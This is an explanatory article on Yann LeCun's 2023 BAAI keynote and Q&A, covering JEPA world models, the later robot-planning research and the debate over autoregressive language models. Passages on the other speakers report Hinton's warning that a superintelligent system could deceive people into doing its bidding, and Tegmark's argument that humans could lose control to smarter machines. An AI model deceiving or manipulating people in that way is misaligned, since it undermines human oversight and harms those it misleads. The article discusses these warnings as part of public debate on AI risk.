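# Yann LeCun's keynote and Q&amp;A with Zhu Jun at the 2023 BAAI Conference in Beijing

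## What happened at the session, and what was being argued about at the time?

On 9 June 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a keynote by video link to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). He then took questions from Zhu Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University. LeCun is best known for convolutional neural networks, a design behind much modern image recognition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often likened to a Nobel Prize for computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of the company AMI Labs.

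At the conference, LeCun proposed machines that would plan their actions using a learned model of the world. He predicted that within five years people would abandon autoregressive language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, which write text one word or piece of a word at a time. He also told Zhu Jun that the risks of superintelligent AI exist but that careful engineering can remove them. Several other speakers there disagreed with him on this last point, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared the Turing Award.

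### The conference and the four questions

BAAI is a non-profit laboratory backed by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's local government, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023). It was founded in November 2018 and has held its conference every year since 2019. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) reports that more than 200 scholars and practitioners attended, some of them online, and that the event is nicknamed the "AI Spring Festival Gala" for its roster of stars. China Policy says the conference ran to 11 June, but the programme in LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) covers only 9 and 10 June, and Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) also gives 10 June as the last day.

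Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, also spoke on the first morning. In CSIS's *Wu Zhaohui, Member of the Party Group and Vice Minister*, a translated newspaper report, he credits ChatGPT with hastening the arrival of general AI and starting a new industrial revolution.

LeCun's talk was titled "Towards machines that can learn, reason and plan". The fullest record of it is *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), which reproduces the live captions on PingWest, a Chinese technology news site. LeCun spoke by video link, very early in the morning his time. The link dropped while he was explaining how language models learn, and he later resumed. Afterwards the host introduced Zhu Jun as a Tsinghua professor and BAAI's chief scientist in machine learning, and hoped to keep the questions to ten minutes. Zhu said he had chosen a few questions from many.

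He began by asking whether generative models, meaning systems that produce text or images, would inevitably make factual and logical errors. He pointed out that such a model can by definition produce many different outputs, that users often want this variety, and that its training data may contain conflicting facts.

Zhu next asked about the "intrinsic cost" module, a fixed component that scores outcomes as good or bad and is supposed to keep LeCun's proposed machine safe. He had read LeCun's paper on the design, and he shared a worry that a commenter had posted under it online that the module might not work as specified. He then asked about symbolic logic. Logical rules seem a natural way to write constraints on a machine, but they are hard to combine with the methods used to train neural networks, and Zhu asked whether LeCun meant to bridge the two or leave logic out. Finally, he asked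 for a preview of a public debate in Toronto on 22 June about whether AI is an existential risk to humanity. LeCun and the next speaker in Beijing, the physicist Max Tegmark, were both due to take part.

### How far the record can be trusted

The captions come with a warning that they are a rough draft and may not be verbatim, and they do contain errors. ChatGPT appears as "Chet, JVT", and language models "elucidate" stories where LeCun must have said "hallucinate". Errors like these are easy to correct, but a few others reverse or scramble the meaning. LeCun seems to urge researchers to use less reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) because it is "extremely efficient", when his argument only makes sense with "inefficient". In his last answer he recommends "objectives that minimize the inference time", which would mean making the machine faster. Throughout the talk, however,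 he had described objectives that the machine minimises *at* inference time, that is, while it is in use.

The record also has gaps, the worst of them in Zhu Jun's question about the cost module. The screen froze just as he was saying what the agent might end up doing, so only the first half of the question LeCun answered survives.

PingWest printed a Chinese summary above the captions and labelled it as written by ChatGPT. The summary covers little more than the opening minutes of the talk and omits the exchange with Zhu Jun, so it doesn't help with the doubtful passages. Synced's article is a limited check on the captions because it seems to draw on the same text. It quotes LeCun as saying that language models "could use toxic content", an odd phrase that also appears in the captions (he probably said "spew" or "produce"). Its account of LeCun also stops at the end of his talk.

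The abstract of a seminar he gave at Harvard on 23 May, under almost the same title, is a better check on the substance. In *Towards Machines That Can Learn, Reason and Plan*, LeCun (2023) describes a modular architecture centred on a predictive world model and says that autoregressive language models "fall short". The captions are therefore reliable on the general argument, but only a recording could settle the doubtful places in the wording of his answers.

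### The quarrel of spring 2023

The argument had been running for about ten weeks when LeCun spoke. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell complained on a World Economic Forum podcast that many people misread the letter as a ban on AI research. He had signed because the technology was moving fast, governments were moving slowly, and the regulation it needed did not yet exist.

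Then on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, compared it with the March letter. The March signatories had asked for a halt to the next generation of systems, whereas the May signatories asked more generally that the world make it "a global priority" to keep AI from wiping out humanity, a danger they classed with pandemics and nuclear war. Because the statement contained no specific demand, the people building the systems could sign it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both did.

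So did Hinton and Bengio. Hinton had announced at the start of May that he was leaving Google, partly because of his age and partly, as Sara Brown reported for MIT's Sloan School of Management, because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. LeCun signed neither document. (The captions of Tegmark's talk are muddled here, and a reader could mistake LeCun for a signatory.) The three men had shared the Turing Award for deep learning, and Hinton and Bengio were now warning in public that AI might wipe out humanity. In his answers to Zhu Jun, LeCun set himself apart from "some of my colleagues who are more negative about the future".

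### What the other speakers said

Tegmark came on stage directly after LeCun and joked that LeCun's laptop, which had crashed during the talk, was not well aligned. "Alignment" is the field's word for making an AI do what its owner wants. Tegmark argued that a species tends to lose control of its fate when it meets a much more intelligent one, as the woolly mammoth and the Neanderthals did when they met humans. He said Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had already worried that machines might put people in that position, but the problem had become more urgent because systems had improved faster than most researchers expected, and a machine able to do AI research might speed up the development of its successors.

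Tegmark saw two problems to solve, first aligning each machine and then aligning the companies and people who own such machines. For the first, he put his hopes in mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a trained network does what it does. At a minimum, this tells engineers how far to trust a system. The most ambitious version would extract what the network has learned and rebuild it in a form that engineers can prove is safe. He argued that a superintelligent machine could write the proof itself, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a short program that humans fully understand could do the checking.

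He also contradicted LeCun on a factual question, saying that language models do form models of the world. He cited a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet which had built an internal representation of the eight-by-eight board.

According to PingWest's captions, he assured the audience that the pause would leave almost all of their research unaffected. It applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and so mainly to some Western companies. He wanted AI to become more like biotechnology, where a firm must persuade a regulator that a drug is safe before selling it. That message was easier to deliver in Beijing than in San Francisco, and he then ranked China first, Europe second and the United States third on AI regulation.

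The next day, the conference held a forum on AI safety and alignment. Altman opened it by video, although his company's best-known product was not available in China. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) reported that he expected AI systems might exceed human expertise in nearly every domain within ten years. He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for governing a dangerous technology across borders. He proposed international norms, which countries would draw up through an inclusive process, and cooperation to build verifiable trust that developers were making powerful systems safely. Synced's version of the speech has "API governance" and "API systems", but an API is a software connection, so Altman must have said "AI" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of what people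 can). Where the two reports seem to cover the same sentence, Global Times has "AI systems".

Russell held a dialogue with Andrew Yao, a Turing laureate at Tsinghua. According to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell worried most about seemingly unrestrained competition between technology companies. He said humans could lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to humans, and called on governments to regulate. But his view of language models was close to LeCun's. He said they do not understand the world, do not really "answer" questions, and are at most one piece of the puzzle. He added that engineers can show how an aeroplane's shape keeps it in the air, but nobody could yet do anything comparable for a language model.

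This makes it hard to explain the dispute as a split over how impressive ChatGPT was. Tegmark, too, expected that superintelligence would be "nothing like transformers", the type of network behind the language models of 2023. Russell and LeCun agreed that something major was missing, but LeCun saw the missing design as a chance to build safety in, while Russell thought companies would not wait for it.

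Hinton gave the closing talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", which he had also delivered as a public lecture on 25 May, announced in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Much of it concerned hardware. The same program can run on any digital computer, so what it has learned can outlast the machine. Hinton had been studying an alternative, "mortal computation", in which a network learns to use the quirks of one device and needs far less energy. But he had come to think that artificial networks might soon overtake real brains, and that superintelligence could arrive much sooner than he once believed.

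Deception frightened him most. He said a system that is very good at deceiving people can get them to do whatever it likes without needing a body, just as someone who wants to invade a building in Washington only has to convince others that they are saving democracy by doing it. He thought humans had one small advantage because these machines did not evolve and so may lack the aggressive drives of primates. But he knew of no case in which a much less intelligent thing controlled a more intelligent one.

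### What a language model is, and how it learns

LeCun's criticism of language models and his alternative to them both depend on a few ideas that he could assume his audience knew. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Training means finding good values for the weights.

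To do this, engineers define a loss, L, a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The gradient of L is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The training program moves every weight a small step downhill and repeats this a vast number of times:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient and η for the step size. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute all the slopes at once, working backwards from the output through the layers. It requires every operation to be differentiable, which roughly means smooth enough to have a slope. A logical rule that flips from false to true has no useful slope, which is the difficulty behind Zhu Jun's third question.

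Training methods differ in where the loss comes from. In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, and LeCun told the conference that this takes too many labels. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things and receives rewards, and he called the number of trials "insane". Self-supervised learning avoids both problems by hiding part of the input and training the network to predict it from the rest. In slides for a later Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) blanked out the words "piece", "from" and "news" in a sentence about a text from news articles. The network must fill the gaps, and the original sentence supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything. The network also learns a representation of the input, a list of numbers that can be used for other tasks such as translation.

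An autoregressive language model learns by a variant of this exercise in which the hidden part is always the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ it computes the probability of the whole as a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Zhu Jun's first question starts from the point that a program choosing among many plausible continuations will make some wrong choices.

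An ordinary language model's weights change only during training. At inference time, when somebody is using the system, the network computes one token after another. LeCun wanted a machine that would also keep its weights fixed at inference time, but would use gradients to search for the best sequence of actions before taking the first one.

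## What kind of machine did LeCun propose, and how much of it has been built?

LeCun set out the design a year before the Beijing talk in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022). He starts by comparing a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a self-driving system, which may need thousands of trials just to learn to slow down for a bend. He attributes the difference to the teenager's existing model of how the physical world works, which lets the teenager predict a skid without experiencing one.

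Babies learn much of this model by watching. In the keynote, LeCun described an experiment in which someone pushes a toy car off a platform and it appears to float. Five-month-old babies are not surprised, but ten-month-olds stare, because by then they have learned that unsupported objects fall. He wanted machines to learn the same way and then plan using what they had learned.

### The modules and the two modes

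The proposed machine has six modules. Perception turns input from cameras and other sensors into a representation of the current state of the world. The world model predicts the next state from the current one and a proposed action. The actor proposes the actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a "configurator" adjusts all the other modules to the task at hand.

The last module, the cost, gives each state s a number that LeCun likened to discomfort. It has two parts:

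C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the fixed intrinsic cost that Zhu Jun asked about. It might be high when a walking robot falls over or its battery runs low. TC is a trainable "critic" that learns to estimate future intrinsic cost, so the machine doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead.

The machine can act in two ways, which LeCun compared to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In Mode-1, a network called a policy turns the present state directly into an action, without using the world model. In Mode-2, the machine plans by having the actor propose a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state after each action, and the cost module adds up the costs of those states. The actor then alters the actions to lower the total, and repeats this until it finds a good plan. The machine carries out only the first action or first few, observes the result and plans again.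 Control engineers have used this method, which they call model-predictive control, since the 1950s. LeCun's change was to have the machine learn the world model and part of the cost.

A toy case shows how the actor improves a plan. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, the machine adds two actions to it, and the cost is the squared distance between the final state and 4:

C = (a₁ + a₂ − 4)²

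With both actions at 0, the cost is 16. The gradient for each action is 2(a₁ + a₂ − 4) = −8, so raising either action lowers the cost. A downhill step of size 0.1 changes each action by −0.1 × (−8) = 0.8. With both actions at 0.8, the final state is 1.6 and the cost is 5.76. A second step raises both actions to 1.28 and lowers the cost to about 2.07. Further steps bring both actions closer to 2, where the cost is zero. Training uses the same arithmetic, but it changes weights instead of actions.

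This works only because the world model is a network, and a program can compute how the network's output changes when its input changes. A program can't do this for the real world, so a machine without a world model has to try slightly different actions and see how its cost changes, which is slow and sometimes dangerous.

Planning also takes a lot of computation, and the design has only one world model, which can work on one task at a time. LeCun therefore proposed training the Mode-1 policy to reproduce the actions that Mode-2 finds, so that skills that at first need careful planning become automatic.

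### The trip to Beijing

Nobody could plan a long journey one muscle movement at a time. LeCun's example in the keynote was travelling from his New York office to Beijing. At the top level, the cost might be the distance from Beijing, and the plan is to go to the airport and catch a plane. Going to the airport then becomes a goal for the level below, where the plan is to get down to the street and take a taxi. Getting to the street means standing up and walking to the door, and the breakdown continues down to millisecond-by-millisecond control of the muscles.

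The upper levels work because some things can be predicted only in general terms. A driver can't predict where the car will be in its lane in half an hour, because that depends on other cars and traffic lights, but can predict roughly when it will arrive. Each level of the machine would therefore need its own representation of the world, less detailed than the one below and able to support predictions further ahead.

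According to PingWest's captions, LeCun acknowledged that no one had built the architecture or proved that it could work, and that hierarchical planning was a big problem that "we don't know how to solve with machine learning today".

### Why predicted video blurs, and what JEPA does instead

The obvious way to learn a world model is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video. LeCun showed attempts at this from 2016 onwards, and the predicted frames were blurry. Suppose that a car reaches a fork and turns left in half of the training videos and right in the other half. Call left −1 and right +1. If the network must give a single answer p and its loss is the squared error, the average loss is

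½(p + 1)² + ½(p − 1)² = p² + 1

which is smallest at p = 0, a direction the car never takes. In a picture, the equivalent is a faint smear of car on both roads.

Language models avoid this problem because they can give every token in their vocabulary its own probability, but no program can list every possible video frame. Most of what a program would have to predict in a video is also useless, such as the ripples on a pond or the leaves of a tree in the wind.

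LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be the video so far and y its continuation. One encoder turns x into a representation sₓ, another turns y into s_y, and a predictor tries to get from the first to the second. The prediction error is

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z))

where D measures distance and z is a "latent variable", which stands for whatever x doesn't reveal. At the fork, z could be 0 for left and 1 for right. Because the comparison takes place between representations, the encoders can leave out the leaves and the ripples altogether.

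E is an energy function, which gives a low number to pairs that belong together and a high number to pairs that don't. To judge whether y is a plausible continuation of x, the program finds the value of z that makes E smallest. Unlike probabilities, energies don't have to add up to one, so the program never has to consider every possible future.

### Collapse

The network can easily make the energy low for real pairs without learning anything. If both encoders ignore their input and always produce the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right, and the energy is zero for every pair, including absurd ones.

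A contrastive method prevents this collapse by also showing the network mismatched pairs and raising their energy. LeCun objected that the number of mismatched pairs needed may grow exponentially with the length of the representation. He preferred adding loss terms that force the representations to carry information. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) describes the version he presented in Beijing as the core of his talk.

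The training program takes a batch of n images and makes two distorted versions of each, for example by cropping and recolouring. The network turns these into two sets of vectors, U and V, each vector having d components. The loss is

L = 25 · inv(U, V) + 25 · [var(U) + var(V)] + cov(U) + cov(V)

with

inv(U, V) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − vᵢ‖²

var(U) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(uʲ) + 0.0001))

cov(U) = (1/d) Σⱼ≠ₖ [Cov(uʲ, uᵏ)]²

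Here uᵢ is the vector for image i, and uʲ is the list of values that component j takes across the batch. The invariance term pulls the vectors for the two versions of an image together, and on its own it would cause collapse. The variance term penalises any component whose standard deviation across the batch falls below 1, so the network can't give every image the same vector. The network could still satisfy both terms by making all the components copies of one another, so the covariance term penalises components that rise and fall together.

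Bardes and colleagues used the standard deviation instead of the variance because the slope of the variance shrinks to zero as the vectors approach collapse, just when a strong slope is most needed to prevent it.

A JEPA with a latent variable z can also collapse if z can hold as much information as s_y, because the predictor can then copy the answer from z without using x. Engineers therefore have to limit how much information z can hold, for instance by allowing it only a few values.

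### What LeCun asked the audience to give up, and his evidence

LeCun asked his audience to abandon generative models, probabilistic modelling and contrastive methods, and to use less reinforcement learning. He accepted generative models for text but thought it hopeless to predict every detail of a video. He rejected probabilistic modelling because an encoder that discards detail can't be run backwards to give the probability of its input. He wanted regularised methods such as VICReg to replace contrastive ones. He said researchers should use reinforcement learning only where planning is impossible, because it needs so many trials.

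Some later work has departed from this advice. *VJEPA* (2026) puts probabilities back into a JEPA so that a planner can track its uncertainty. It applies them to future representations rather than the raw video, which avoids LeCun's objection about running the encoder backwards.

His best evidence in 2023 came from still images. He said that a system called I-JEPA reached about 81% on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, without "data augmentation", meaning the distorted copies that VICReg needs. I-JEPA hides several blocks of a picture and predicts their representations from the rest. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) reports 81.1% for a simple classifier trained on top of the frozen network. The best rival in its comparison that used augmentation, iBOT, scored 81.0%.

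That score came from I-JEPA's largest network at double the usual resolution. At the usual resolution, I-JEPA scored 79.3%, while the masked autoencoder, a generative method, scored 77.2% with a network of the same size. LeCun told the audience that I-JEPA worked "so much better". A two-point gap hardly justifies that, although the gap was much wider on iNat18, a species-recognition test (47.6% against 32.9%).

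I-JEPA also did not use VICReg to avoid collapse. Instead, it made one encoder a slowly moving average of the other, and Bardes and colleagues had complained that nobody clearly understood why such tricks work. VICReg scored 73.2% with an older type of network. So the experiment supported predicting representations, but not the method LeCun recommended for training them.

### Zhu Jun's question about logic

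The whole design relies on gradients, which is why Zhu Jun asked where symbolic logic would fit. LeCun said he was "very skeptical" of attempts to combine neural networks with symbols, because symbolic operations aren't differentiable. He wanted every module to be differentiable, including the cost module.

When the true cost has no useful slope, he said, engineers should find a smooth substitute, and searching through discrete options without gradients should be "the last resort". Engineers already use a smooth substitute when they train a classifier. They want to reduce the number of mistakes, but they minimise a smooth quantity that falls as that number does. Similarly, a rule that a robot's speed must stay below 5 could become a cost of max(0, speed − 5)², which is zero up to that speed and rises smoothly above it.

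This is a reasonable answer about efficiency, but it leaves part of Zhu's question open. He had suggested using logic to state constraints, and a smooth cost is weaker than a constraint because a planner can accept some cost in exchange for a gain elsewhere.

### From video to a robot arm

Two years after the keynote, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) reported the first large test of the idea on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the representations of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements. Nobody labelled the clips or marked which attempts had succeeded.

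The researchers gave the robot each task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The cost was the distance between the photograph's representation and the one the model predicted. They tested this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each. The arm reached the target position in every trial. Averaged over the two laboratories, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%.

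Those are good results for a robot with no practice in the room, but the experiment fell short of LeCun's design in two ways. For picking and placing, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so people had broken down the task, which LeCun wanted machines to learn to do. The planner also sampled many random action sequences, kept the best, sampled again around those and repeated, rather than using gradients. This is close to what LeCun had described to Zhu Jun as a last resort.

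### A simpler cure for collapse

V-JEPA 2 still relied on the moving-average trick. PLDM, an earlier attempt to train a world model with terms derived from VICReg, needed a loss with seven parts and was hard to keep stable. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) cut the loss to two parts, the prediction error and a term called SIGReg.

SIGReg comes from LeJEPA, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in 2025. It pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, a round cloud of points with a bell curve in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so the program projects it onto 1,024 random lines and checks each projection for a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that if every possible projection matches, the whole cloud does. A collapsed network fails the test badly because its cloud is a single point.

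LeWorldModel has 15 million weights, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained vision network, with broadly similar success on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into place. Maes and colleagues also tried a version of the floating-car test. When they made objects jump to random positions, the model's prediction error rose sharply, but a sudden change of colour had no significant effect.

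The model did worst against its rivals on the easiest task, moving a dot between two rooms, probably because such a simple world has too little variety to fill a cloud in many dimensions. It could also plan only a short way ahead, and like V-JEPA 2 it searched by sampling.

### The first learned hierarchy

In October 2026 Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, published a working version of the layered planner in *H-JEPA*. It stacks up to four world models, each with its own representation and each covering twice as much time per step as the one below. The top level plans towards the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the goal for the next level down, and the bottom level produces the movements. Every level plans by gradient descent on the actions, as in the toy case above.

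The clearest success was in guiding a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. A three-level model succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 18% for a single-level model, and used less computation during planning. The upper levels retained information about the robot's location but not its legs, which is the kind of abstraction LeCun had predicted in 2022.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the gain depended on both the subgoals and the abstraction. In the bottom level's representation, almost every distant place in the maze was about equally far from the goal, so the gradient gave little guidance. Measuring distance in an upper level's representation helped, but the three-level model still succeeded only about 22% of the time when the planner searched at the bottom level alone. A hierarchy that divided up time but used the same representation throughout had roughly half of H-JEPA's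 success rate.

The method was less reliable elsewhere. On the block-pushing task, three levels did worse than two, probably because the recordings were too short to train the upper levels properly. Useful abstraction appeared only where some things in the scene changed much faster than others, and it hardly appeared in the object-handling tasks.

A more basic weakness appeared when Zhang and colleagues trained on real video of robots in many different rooms. The network learned to represent the room and not the robot, because the room was easier to predict. SIGReg did not prevent this, since different rooms still produced different representations. Planning failed completely until the team added a loss term that required the network to infer the action taken between two successive states. A JEPA's main advantage is that it can discard what it can't predict, but here it discarded information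 about the robot that was necessary for planning. The team only compared planned movements with recorded human ones and hadn't yet tried the method on a physical robot.

Planning also still takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that it takes 30 to 90 rounds of gradient descent on between 25 and 800 starting sequences at each level. The paper replaces these rounds with a network that proposes candidate plans in one pass, and the program then picks the best one. This is close to LeCun's idea for turning Mode-2 into Mode-1.

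Researchers have built the perception module, the world model and the planning loop, and have started on the hierarchy. All three robot-planning systems use the distance to a picture of the goal as their cost. None of them has an intrinsic cost with built-in drives and limits, a critic that learns to predict that cost, or a configurator.

### AMI Labs and the rival route

LeCun left Meta in late 2025. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, reportedly the largest first funding round for any European start-up. AMI Labs, which Alexandre LeBrun runs from Paris, had about a dozen staff and no product in early June. Tech Times also describes two preprints that LeCun's research circle posted in late May. One gives a formal proof supporting JEPA's training target, and the other is a benchmark on which current world models proved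 brittle.

Other laboratories still use the generative approach that LeCun told his audience to abandon. Their world models produce video, frame by frame, in response to a user's or an agent's actions. Maes and colleagues list some that imitate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike, and others, such as Genie, that generate new worlds to explore. An agent can learn a policy by practising inside the generated world, and then it no longer needs the model. But generating video for every candidate plan is slow, and Assran and colleagues found that earlier attempts to control real robots with this approach had produced limited results.

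But these models have been useful despite the blur, and the two camps overlap more than the keynote suggested. LeCun named the Dreamer series, by the researcher Danijar Hafner, as an example of planning with a learned model. Maes and colleagues class its fourth version, from 2025, as generative.

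## Was he right that language models could not be fixed and would soon be abandoned?

Zhu Jun first asked whether generative models have to make errors to produce the variety that people want. LeCun replied that nobody could fix the errors while the model still wrote one token after another. He compared this with giving a talk, where a speaker may improvise the words but plans the order of the points. He predicted that "certainly within 5 years" nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive language models.

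Earlier that morning, LeCun had called language models "amazingly good" as aids to writing and programming. But he expected something better to replace them because he thought their flaws came from the method itself.

His answer didn't address variety, which need not cause errors. A theorem can have many correct proofs, and a model could in principle produce only those. Conflicting data is a harder problem. If a third of the texts on a subject give the wrong date, a model that imitates them faithfully will give the wrong date about a third of the time. But a model that produced its whole answer at once would make the same errors, so this isn't an argument against generating text token by token.

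### Computation, experience and planning

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it does about the same amount of arithmetic whether the next word is obvious or settles a hard problem. LeCun gave this as a reason why such systems can't reason properly. A model can get round the limit by writing out its working, since a thousand tokens of working mean a thousand passes through the network. In *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) called this tricking the model into generating more tokens, and objected that people reason internally and not in language. That may be a good argument about efficiency, but in making it he concedes that the total amount of computation isn't fixed.

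He also argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. His slides for an April lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), compare a language model's training data with what a child sees. A typical language model learns from about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in a similar number of bytes through the optic nerves. Most of the child's data is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next, though LeCun says that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy. The comparison is a reason to train on more than text, but it doesn't show that a model must stop predicting tokens.

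His complaint about planning is easier to test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a model's internal activity as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before it began the second line, the model activated representations of possible rhymes, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that one, the model wrote a different line ending in a different rhyme. So a model can produce one word at a time and still plan ahead, although choosing a rhyme a few words in advance is very modest planning.

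### The compounding-error formula

LeCun's most mathematical argument concerned the length of an answer. He pictured all possible sequences of tokens as a huge tree, with the correct answers forming a small part of it. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of leaving the correct part, that these errors are independent, and that there is no way back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

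P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For LeCun's argument to work, "1-e to the power n" in PingWest's captions must mean (1 − e)ⁿ, not 1 − eⁿ. With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun said the only remedy within the existing method was to make e as small as possible.

That remedy is more effective than he suggested. If e falls to 0.001, the 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model write about ten times as much at the same reliability, so the formula alone sets no particular limit on length.

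LeCun's argument also rests on doubtful assumptions. Most tokens carry little risk of error, because they finish a word or a stock phrase. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Shvets and Beir, 2025) argues that errors cluster at the 5 to 10% of tokens where the model makes a real decision. If only 50 tokens in an answer of 1,000 carry the 1% risk, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. An unexpected token also often leads to another correct answer, because many wordings and methods are acceptable.

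The assumption that does the most damage is that there is no way back. Suppose instead that a derailed answer returns to the right track with probability r at each step. In the long run, the answer must derail as often as it recovers. If π is the share of time on track, then

π × e = (1 − π) × r, so π = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, this gives 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, and the figure doesn't fall as the answer gets longer.

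This helps only if the model can detect its mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, showed that a model can learn to do so. The laboratory used reinforcement learning to reward a language model for correct final answers in mathematics and programming. The model began to recheck its working and try other methods, while still writing one token at a time. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

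Small errors can also build up in LeCun's own system. His April slides describe its world model as "applied auto-regressively", meaning that each predicted state feeds the next prediction. The system corrects for these errors by replanning as it goes. The slides no longer include the (1 − e)ⁿ argument.

### What happens on long tasks

Some of the measurements look like LeCun's formula. The evaluation group METR had tested AI agents on software and research tasks and recorded how long each task took a skilled person. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reanalysed the results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that they fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. Ord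 warned that other kinds of task might not follow the same pattern.

But METR had also found that the length of task the best agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents still succeed less often on longer tasks, as LeCun said they would, but the drop now comes at much greater lengths. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

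In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, yet the models grew less accurate as it went on, and they made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier ones. This is worse than LeCun assumed, since the e in his formula stays constant. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting a model reason before each answer reduced it.

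A procedure outside the model can do much more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues tested one on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves, so even one error per thousand moves would make it practically impossible to finish without a mistake. For each move, the researchers made several fresh calls to the model and accepted an answer only when it led by enough votes. The system made every move correctly. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the result is evidence about carrying out a long plan, not finding one.

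### Objections from the next two speakers

Tegmark cited the Othello network from *Emergent World Representations* (2023), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues, as evidence that language models form models of the world. They trained a small GPT-type network on about 20 million games of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules, yet the move it rated most likely was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

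The researchers then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong on under 2% of squares. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so they also altered the activity to flip a disc on the internal board. The network then predicted moves legal on the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe can read this.

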